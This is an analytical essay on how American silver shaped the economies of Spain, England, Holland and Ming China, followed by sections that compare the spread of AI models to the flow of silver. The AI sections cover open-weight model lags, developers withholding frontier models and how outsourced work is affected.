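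The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A year's mining usually equaled about 1.5 percent of Europe's money stock, so mining 10 percent more added little. Palma calculates that the stock was only 0.21 percent higher after six years, so output rose more than four times as much as money did. The six countries probably received more than the European average, which would explain part of the difference. But in Brzezinski and colleagues' study of lost fleets, Spanish output changed roughly one for one with the money stock, so the estimated effect on output looks high.

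For England, Palma could trace the metal through the mint. A 1 percent rise in American production relative to the European stock led, a year later, to a 1.6 percent rise in minting relative to England's own stock of coin. English output then rose over eight or nine years, much as it did in the six countries together. The English and Dutch figures are better than most because historians built them from the output of industries and farms rather than from wages and rents.

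### The "Goldilocks" study

Chen and colleagues extended this work to eight countries and the years 1530–1780. They divided the countries into three groups: Spain, which received the metal first; England, Holland, France and Italy; and countries further east. They estimated how output responded over 15 years when the yearly inflow doubled relative to Europe's money stock, and when a maritime disaster destroyed 1 percent of that stock.

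| | Inflow doubles | Disaster destroys 1% of Europe's money |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Output about 2% higher, back to normal after four years | Up to 8% lower, and still 4% lower after 15 years |
| England, Holland, France, Italy | About 2% higher within a year, and higher for about seven years | About 5% lower within five years, then a full recovery |
| Germany, Poland, Sweden | No clear effect | A smaller and later fall, with recovery after about ten years |

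On Palma's figures, a doubling would raise output by about 6 percent, three times as much as here. The difference may be partly due to the period studied. Palma's main estimates stop in 1700 because annual gold figures are missing after that, and his estimated effect shrinks when he includes the eighteenth century.

In drafts of 2022 and 2023, Chen and colleagues added up these temporary effects over 250 years and concluded that American metals had raised western European output by 41 percent, more than half of its total growth of 77 percent. That is far more than the data can support. If doubling the inflow for one year raises output by 2 percent for seven years, an inflow that stayed doubled would keep output about 14 percent higher. To reach 41 percent, the inflow would have to double between two and three times. It mostly moved between 1 and 2 percent of the money stock, a single doubling,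 and it never stopped. In the abstract of the final article, published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues leave out the claim of "more than half" and write only that the metals fostered growth by stimulating trade and capital accumulation.

The results for single industries suggest how this happened. After a doubling of the inflow, Dutch farm output rose by about 5 percent, probably because investors drained new land. In the draft, output of beer and soap also rose by 2 percent, schooling by 1.5 percent, and shipbuilding by a large but uncertain amount. In England, livestock output rose by 5 percent. Leather and woolen cloth followed, then trade and transport after several years. More livestock and services meant more paid work for young women, who may have married later and had fewer children as a result.

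Chen and colleagues describe this part as exploratory. They looked at many industries without adjusting for the number of tests, so at their 90 percent confidence level about three in thirty unrelated industries would seem to respond by chance. English tin and iron output fell.

They also roughly calculated how much investment mattered. Prices in silver rose by about 0.5 percent a year, so wealth kept in silver slowly lost value. If people held 3.5 percent less money for that reason and bought land, ships or animals instead, the capital stock would have grown by between 0.25 and 5.8 percent over five to ten years. Most of the gain must therefore have come from trade, as more people specialized in what they did best and sold it farther away.

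### A steadier supply

England and Holland had another advantage over Spain: they received enough silver to benefit without depending dangerously on any one fleet. The yearly inflow averaged about 10 percent of Spain's money stock, but only about 2.5 percent of the combined stock of the four countries that received it next, which was about four times as large. Each shipment's silver also reached London or Amsterdam over several years, which smoothed out the loss of a single convoy. Chen and colleagues find that interest rates in these countries did not rise after such losses and even fell at first, perhaps because Spanish lenders moved their money abroad.

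They estimate that without the eleven largest disasters, Spain's economy would have grown by 103 percent between 1530 and 1780 instead of 36 percent. England and Holland grew by 255 percent. The disasters would then account for (103 − 36) / (255 − 36), or about 30 percent of the gap.

That share is probably too high. It assumes that Spain never recovered from any of the eleven losses, but Brzezinski and colleagues studied 33 losses and found that output was back to normal after four years. Big losses may do more lasting harm than small ones. But Chen and colleagues describe their eleven as both large and followed by a financial crisis, and if they chose them partly because a crisis followed, they would be more likely to find lasting damage. The growth figures are also for total output, so part of the gap comes from England's faster population growth.

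### Merchants and kings

Silver and the trade it paid for may also have changed who held power. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and limits on the king, but could win them only where the king was already fairly weak. In England and the Netherlands, private merchants ran much of the ocean trade, and many supported Parliament against Charles I or the Dutch revolt against Philip II. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled who could trade, so the profits strengthened the king and the merchants who depended on him.

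They tested this using the share of people living in cities as a stand-in for income. Cities grew most in countries that traded across the Atlantic, and the effect was stronger where rulers had faced more constraints at the start. They thought the profits from colonial trade were too small to explain this growth directly, so the political change must explain most of it. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, Acemoglu (2025) has since placed these ideas in a broader framework, in which institutions influence both how a society divides its income and which technologies it develops.

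The main objection is that kings in England and Iberia may have been equally constrained in 1500, in which case those constraints cannot explain why trade had different effects. António Henriques and Nuno Palma found no sign that Iberian institutions were worse than England's before the civil war of the 1640s, which fits the record of the Cortes. Acemoglu and his coauthors had graded the constraints on each ruler from one to seven, and such grades depend heavily on judgment for centuries with few comparable records.

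A narrower version of the argument holds up better against this objection. In 1500 the countries may have differed in how much a king could gain by controlling ocean trade, rather than in the strength of their parliaments. Spanish kings had silver mines to tax, which gave them a good reason to send every ship through Seville. English kings had no such mines and left more of the trade to private companies. This explanation fits England fairly well but the Dutch less well, because their revolt began in 1568, decades before they had much trade across the oceans.

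### Spain's rivals

In 1600 the king of Spain also ruled Portugal, much of Italy and the southern Low Countries. Portugal broke away in 1640, and Spain recognized Dutch independence in 1648 and gave up territory to France in 1659. Throughout this time Spain kept the richest silver mines in the world.

Some of the silver helped Spain's enemies fight. Chen and colleagues find that Dutch military spending rose significantly after more American metal reached Europe. Taxes made a larger difference. Abad and Palma put Spanish public spending at about 2.7 percent of national income in the sixteenth century, and it did not grow much afterward. By the early eighteenth century, British taxes took around a tenth of national income. At those rates, Britain could outspend a country with three times its income. More coin made it possible to collect such taxes, but taxpayers accepted them partly because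 Parliament had approved them.

Silver alone can't explain why England and the Dutch Republic pulled ahead. France and Italy also received it second, but France grew much more slowly and Italy's economy largely stagnated. The gains were also uneven within a country, since English builders' real wages were near their lowest point in the first half of the seventeenth century. American silver probably helped countries that already had active merchants and governments able to tax them, but it is much less likely to have created those advantages. The steadier supply also protected these countries from some of Spain's crises.

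### Do users of AI gain more than its makers?

For AI to follow this pattern, it has to spread quickly from the companies and countries that make it, and so far it has. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026 the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Silver's effects were far slower: Palma estimates that Spain's output responded within about four years of a rise in American production, and that a clear effect in every country took six to nine years.

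People outside the leading AI countries have also adopted AI quickly. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used AI, compared with 28 percent in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. However, high use doesn't necessarily mean large gains, and small rich countries tend to adopt any new technology early.

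Users can gain more than OpenAI takes in even if they place a modest value on its service. Its annualized revenue of about $50 billion, divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, is about $42 a year each, or 11 cents a day. If the average user would have paid 25 cents a day, each gains about 14 cents.

Some users report much larger gains. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At $40 an hour for 46 weeks, that is worth almost $13,000 a year, several times the price of even a $200-a-month subscription. But Google took part in the study, and people are poor judges of how much time they save. Also, 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The Danish workers Humlum and Vestergaard studied saved only about 3 percent of their time.

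Firms can also combine cheap models with expensive ones. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon's downloadable model Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Suppose Opus costs $1 a task. A firm with 100 tasks could pay $10 to try them all on Ergo and $35 to send the failures to Opus. If Opus can do every task Ergo can, the firm gets 85 tasks done for $45, instead of the $100 it would pay to get the same result from Opus alone. The firm needs a cheap way to identify the failures, which programmers often have but lawyers usually don't.

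History suggests that makers rarely keep most of the gain from what they make. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Manidis and Roberts (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *The Commanding Heights*. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that men who never built a locomotive made the great railroad fortunes. These examples are well chosen, but James Watt did become rich from his steam engine, and the reasoning behind the argument is more useful. They reason that new frontier models become commodities within months, so lasting profits should go to whoever controls a scarce position that AI must pass through to be useful.

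Those people are neither the makers of AI nor its ordinary users. Manidis and Roberts call such positions Commanding Heights and distinguish them from temporary bottlenecks, because growth in the activity that depends on a Height strengthens its owner's hold. It may be hard to tell the two apart in advance. Rastogi (2026), in *The Battle for the Spoils of Intelligence, Part II*, argues that large rents attract rivals, substitutes and regulators. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons feared for Britain's future because its use of coal could not keep growing, and the owner of a coal mine in 1900 might well have thought it was a Commanding Height. Coal use peaked in 1956, but Britain went on using more energy because people switched to oil, gas and electricity.

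Manidis and Roberts also expect rich countries to use AI for office work that they once sent to poorer ones, with the savings going to firms in places such as New York. A country that sold this work is closer to the position of Saxony, whose mines had to compete with American metal, than to that of England, which had cloth to sell for silver. People in that country can use AI as cheaply as anyone else, but they may lose their best export.

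### Access that makers can withhold

Spanish law forbade taking coin out of the country without a license, but most of the American silver left anyway. Keeping it would have done Spain little good, since silver is useful as money only when someone spends it. An AI developer, by contrast, can refuse to sell a model and still use it.

Developers already do this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Whatever the motive, outsiders can't buy those models. A developer can also give some users access to a model that their competitors can't buy. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory,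 according to The Quantum Insider.

Manidis and Roberts expect governments to take this further. They predict that only the United States and China will be able to keep developing frontier models, and that officials will keep the most powerful ones in secure government facilities and use them for statecraft. Everyone else would buy from a separate commercial frontier. There is some sign that the gap is larger where military value is high. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's general figure.

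Governments can also restrict the chips, as the United States does by limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers seem to be getting around these limits, as smugglers got around the limits on Spanish silver. PBS News reported that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips. The controls have not stopped a Chinese company from making the best downloadable model, but they could still matter a good deal, because a whole economy needs far more chips to use AI than one company needs to train a good model.

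AI differs most from silver in that it can help make better AI. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Suppose a leading developer is three months ahead and an unreleased model lets it work one and a half times as fast. After a year it has made 18 months of progress at its rivals' pace, and its lead has grown to nine months. A lead of a given length also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A developer three months behind has about 60 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

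Competition limits how long a developer can keep its best model to itself. A company that does so gives up sales while still paying for chips, and a rival a few months behind can take its customers. Rivals may also learn from published research or hire its staff. Withholding is therefore easier for a company with another source of money, such as a government contract, or when all the leaders do it together.

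Users who rely on open-weight models depend on developers continuing to publish them. Raschka estimates that the best American one, Ergo, is about six months behind, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, the delay would roughly double. His three-month figure measures the gap to the best model on sale. If the leading developers stopped selling their best models, open-weight models would appear to be catching up even while the developers' real lead was growing.

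## Ming China: where silver was worth most

English and Dutch merchants sent much of the silver they earned to Asia, where the biggest buyers were Chinese. In 1568, 100 kilograms of silver bought about 17 kilograms of gold in China but only about 8 kilograms in the Spanish Empire.

### Why China needed silver

China's demand for silver grew out of a failed paper currency. The first Ming emperor, Hongwu (r. 1368–1398), banned gold and silver as money and issued notes that holders could not exchange for metal. By 1425 the notes no longer worked as a currency, according to von Glahn (2019) in *The Changing Significance of Latin American Silver in the Chinese Economy*. The government also lacked the copper to make enough bronze coins and stopped minting them in the early 1430s. People paid with uncoined silver instead, but output from China's own mines rose only briefly.

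Taxes added to the demand for silver. The early Ming state collected taxes in goods and labor, then gradually switched to silver. From 1583 it required silver for a large part of its taxes (Melitz 2018, *Some Doubts about the Economic Analysis of the Flow of Silver*). Even a farmer who rarely bought anything then had to sell something to get the silver.

China's monetary history explains its demand for silver better than Hamilton's view that people in Asia had an inexplicable liking for hoarding treasure. Melitz points out that earlier dynasties had backed their notes with silver, so silver was the obvious replacement when paper money failed. Melitz argues that if those dynasties had used gold, China would have imported gold and sold much the same silk, porcelain and tea to pay for it.

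Japan supplied silver first, after miners developed rich deposits there in the 1530s. Ships carried some American silver across the Pacific to Manila, where Spain founded a colony in 1571, and European merchants brought the rest through the Indian Ocean. Von Glahn estimates that between 1550 and 1645 China imported about 2,500 tons over the Pacific, 1,200 tons through Europe and 3,600 to 3,800 tons from Japan.

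The American part was only about a seventh of what American mines produced up to 1645, based on the production figures that Palma and Silva use. Other estimates are much higher. Chaunu, whom Melitz cites, thought that over a third of American silver went to the Far East. Smuggling explains some of the disagreement. Spanish law limited a year's trade to 500,000 pesos, but in 1601 a single ship, the *Santo Tomas*, carried five times that value. Cao and Flynn (2019), in *Global Quantification and Inventory Demand for Silver in China*, believe that the Manila ships carried at least 2 million pesos a year throughout the seventeenth century. That is about 52 tons a year, whereas von Glahn estimates an average of about 34 tons a year for the Pacific route from 1571 to 1645.

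### The profit on a round trip

Suppose a merchant takes silver from Seville to Canton, buys gold there and sells the gold for silver back in Seville. If R is the number of ounces of silver that an ounce of gold costs, the gross profit is

profit = R in Spain / R in China − 1.

Melitz gives ratios for China and the Spanish Empire as a whole, which can stand in for the two ports.

| Date | R in China | R in the Spanish Empire | Gold for 100 kg of silver in China | Gold for 100 kg of silver in Spain | Gross profit |
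|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1568 | 6 | 12.12 | 16.7 kg | 8.3 kg | 102% |
| 1596 | 7.5 | 12.12 | 13.3 kg | 8.3 kg | 62% |
| 1620 | 8–10 | 13.13 | 10–12.5 kg | 7.6 kg | 31–64% |
| 1635–40 | 13 | 13.13 | 7.7 kg | 7.6 kg | 1% |
| 1650–86 | 10 | 15.45 | 10 kg | 6.5 kg | 55% |

In 1596 the merchant's 100 kilograms of silver would have bought 13.3 kilograms of gold in China. In Spain, where gold was worth 12.12 times its weight in silver, that gold was worth about 162 kilograms of silver.

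The voyage out and back took at least 18 months and possibly two years. Over two years, a profit of 62 percent comes to about 27 percent a year, before subtracting the cost of the ship and crew or allowing for the risk of losing everything. Gold also took up space and money that could have gone into silk. In 1630 the Chinese writer He Qiaoyuan reported that silk yarn worth 100 taels of silver at home sold for 200 to 300 taels in Manila. (A tael was a little over an ounce.) Melitz cites figures for 16 ships that carried gold from Canton to London between 1729 and 1741. The gross margin was 30 percent on the gold and almost 150 percent on the rest of the cargo.

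So the round trip in the table was possible, but few Europeans seem to have made it before 1700. In 1609 a Spanish official, Pedro de Baeza, urged the crown to buy Chinese gold and promised a profit of 75 or 80 percent. The crown apparently wasn't persuaded. China sold its gold mainly to Japan and India, while Europeans spent their silver on silk and porcelain, which were cheap for them because silver was worth so much in China.

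### How the prices met

Dennis Flynn and Arturo Giráldez made this price gap the center of their history of world trade. In *Cycles of Silver* (2002), they argue that China's switch to silver doubled the metal's value there relative to the rest of the world, and that the chance of profit then set off the great expansion of mining in Spanish America and Japan. In *Born Again* (2007), they describe European traders as middlemen and China's demand as a driving force.

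As the silver arrived, its price in China fell, and by about 1640 it was worth the same there as elsewhere. Flynn's *Silver in global context, 1400-1800* describes this as the first of two cycles. By 1700 silver was again worth 50 percent more in China, because the country's growing population needed more money, and by 1750 the gap had closed.

Prices converged only briefly in 1640, which weakens the convergence as evidence for this theory. By the 1660s an ounce of gold again cost only about 10 ounces of silver in China, but more than 15 in the Spanish Empire. Melitz thinks Japan caused both the convergence and its reversal. Japanese merchants had been buying Chinese gold with silver from their growing mines, which raised the price of gold in China. They stopped in the 1630s, and the price soon fell back. The early date of the reversal is also a problem for Flynn's second cycle. China's population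 had dropped by about a fifth after 1630 and began to recover only around 1700, so population growth can't have reopened the gap.

Melitz also finds that China imported less silver from Europe when the gap was wide (the correlation is −0.65). This is inconclusive evidence against the idea that merchants were chasing the difference in price because, as Melitz accepts, large imports would themselves have narrowed the gap.

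The evidence for the eighteenth century is much better. After 1750 the gold-silver ratios in China and Europe stayed close and moved together, as we would expect if traders quickly exploited any difference. Merchants could no longer profit by swapping one metal for the other, but silver kept arriving, at about 90 tons a year in 1785–91, because foreigners still wanted tea and silk and merchants could profit by trading silver for them.

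### Asian trade without American metal

The sea route around Africa opened at almost the same time as the first American treasure arrived, so it is hard to tell which of them made Europe's trade with Asia grow. Palma and Silva used a model to separate their effects. In the model, people in Europe and Asia have the same tastes and need money to buy goods. Before the sea route opens, a European has to pay for 4.3 units of an Asian good to receive one. Afterward, 1.6 units are enough. American metal then reaches Europe each year in amounts based on mine output.

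| | New sea route only | Sea route and American metal |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's peak consumption of Asian goods (medieval level = 1) | About 7 | About 19 |
| Total consumption, 1500–1700 (medieval level = 1) | 7.1 | 14.3 |

These figures come from the 2022 revision. The peak was 13 in the 2016 version and is "up to 20" in the article published in 2024. The total increase partly reflects how Palma and Silva set the later shipping cost, which they chose so that Asian goods took up 1 percent of European income in the eighteenth century, in line with historical estimates. The separate contributions of the route and the metal are more informative. By 1700, the metal accounts for half of all the Asian goods Europeans had consumed.

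The model also reproduces the lopsided trade without assuming that Asians disliked European goods. By 1620, American metal reduces Asia's imports of European goods to 37 percent of what they would otherwise have been, because people there take silver instead. They pay for it with real goods, which costs them the equivalent of 0.42 percent of their income a year. Europeans gain only 0.04 percent, because they all try to spend the windfall at once and drive up prices.

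China may have done better than this. Melitz argues that silver let more people sell their crops for money instead of bartering or growing everything they needed, which would have raised output. The model doesn't include that effect.

### Did a shortage of silver bring down the Ming?

Silver imports fell sharply just before the dynasty collapsed in 1644. Japan had begun to restrict foreign trade in 1636. In Manila, Spaniards violently put down a Chinese uprising in 1639, and Portugal's break with Spain the next year ended the city's trade with Macau. The historian William Atwell has argued that the loss of silver was crucial because, with less money in circulation, prices and incomes fell and the state could not resist rebels and invaders.

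Von Glahn replies that silver imports fell from an average of 115 tons a year in 1636–40 to 50 tons a year in 1641–45, a shortfall of 325 tons over five years. That was 4.3 percent of the roughly 7,500 tons China had imported in the previous century. Imports had also been unusually high in the late 1630s, up from an average of only 70 tons a year in the decade before.

A loss of 4.3 percent could have done harm. Brzezinski and colleagues estimate that losing about the same percentage at sea cut Spain's output by about 4 percent. But Spain lost that silver all at once, while China's shortfall built up over five years. China also had silver from before 1550, so its true loss was less than 4.3 percent.

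Von Glahn's evidence on prices is stronger. If silver had become scarce, it should have bought more rice and more gold. Instead rice prices soared in 1638–42 as harvests failed, and silver was worth less gold than at any time in the previous half century. Raw cotton and cotton cloth did become cheaper, as Atwell's argument requires, but their prices had recovered by the end of the 1640s.

The Taiwanese scholar Li Longsheng estimates higher imports than von Glahn and finds that they stayed high until 1641. Both scholars conclude that imports fell mainly because rebellion, famine and disease had damaged the Chinese economy. National figures can't rule out local shortages, but a lack of silver was probably at most a minor cause of the collapse.

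### Does AI replace the most expensive workers first?

Merchants took silver to the places where it bought the most. By the same logic, companies should first use AI where it replaces the most expensive workers. Suppose that answering a customer's question costs $6 with staff in Chicago, $1.50 with staff in Manila and 50 cents with AI, and that setting up the AI costs $500,000. The company recovers the setup cost after about 91,000 questions if the AI replaces the Chicago staff, but only after 500,000 if it replaces the Manila staff.

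But the cost of switching can reverse the order, just as the cost of a voyage could make gold a poor cargo despite the gap in price. A company that already sends work to Manila has usually written down its procedures and put its records online. If this reduced the setup cost to $80,000, the company would recover it after 80,000 questions, and the jobs in Manila might disappear first.

Employment figures don't yet show which of these is happening. The fall in employment among young American programmers and customer service staff fits the first prediction. But India's technology industry was still growing in early 2025. Its trade body, Nasscom, estimated that companies had added about 126,000 jobs in a year, for a total of 5.8 million. That July the industry's largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive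 blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary.

An executive has reasons to say that, but outsourcing may also drop because of clients' own troubles, much as China's troubles reduced its demand for silver. A better test would compare the same clients' spending on tasks AI does well with spending on tasks it does badly. The Indian figures also predate the much stronger models of 2026.

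AI can also make workers in low-wage countries more competitive. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped them solve 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained more. It also improved the agents' English, especially outside the United States. If wages stay the same, solving 15 percent more problems lowers the cost of each by 13 percent. In the example above, the cost in Manila would fall from $1.50 to about $1.30, which gives a company with staff in Chicago another reason to move the work. But the agents used a much weaker system than those now on sale, which might answer many of the questions alone.

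### When everyone can buy the same AI

The first company to replace its Chicago staff saves $5.50 a question, but only until its competitors do the same and the price of the service falls toward 50 cents. The difference in staff costs between Chicago and Manila then hardly matters for this kind of work, because staff in both cities cost more than the AI. Moving work from a rich country to a poorer one tends to raise wages in the poorer country, whereas both countries can lose work to AI.

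Companies in the poorer country can use AI too, but they save less by replacing their own staff. A $200 monthly subscription costs as much as five hours of work at $40 an hour, or 40 hours at $5. India and the Philippines could therefore lose export income some time before AI makes much difference to firms that serve local customers.

Silver prices in China and elsewhere took decades to converge, partly because ships had to carry the metal across two oceans. AI companies can sell a new model in India and the United States on the same day at the same price per token. China is the largest exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. Using a model in Manila also doesn't reduce what is available in Chicago, unless the data centers are full.

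The cost of a task can still differ between countries because using AI is harder in some than in others. Most models split text in Hindi or Tamil into more tokens than the same text in English, so an answer costs more and may also be worse. Some laws require companies to keep customers' records in the country or have a licensed professional approve the work. Local knowledge also matters, since a programmer who has maintained an airline's booking system for ten years knows things about it that nobody has written down.

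Trust may be the most expensive of these. If a company has to pay someone 90 cents to check each of the AI's answers, the full cost rises to $1.40 per answer. That is $4.60 less than staff in Chicago cost, but only 10 cents less than staff in Manila, and few companies would switch to save 10 cents. As with gold and silver, a price gap can last indefinitely if closing it costs more than it earns.

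Indian companies could export the work of checking AI's work and fitting it to clients' systems, many of which they already know well. This would replace the lost jobs only if clients wanted enough of it. If AI lets one programmer look after five systems instead of one, an outsourcing company needs five times as many systems to keep all its programmers.
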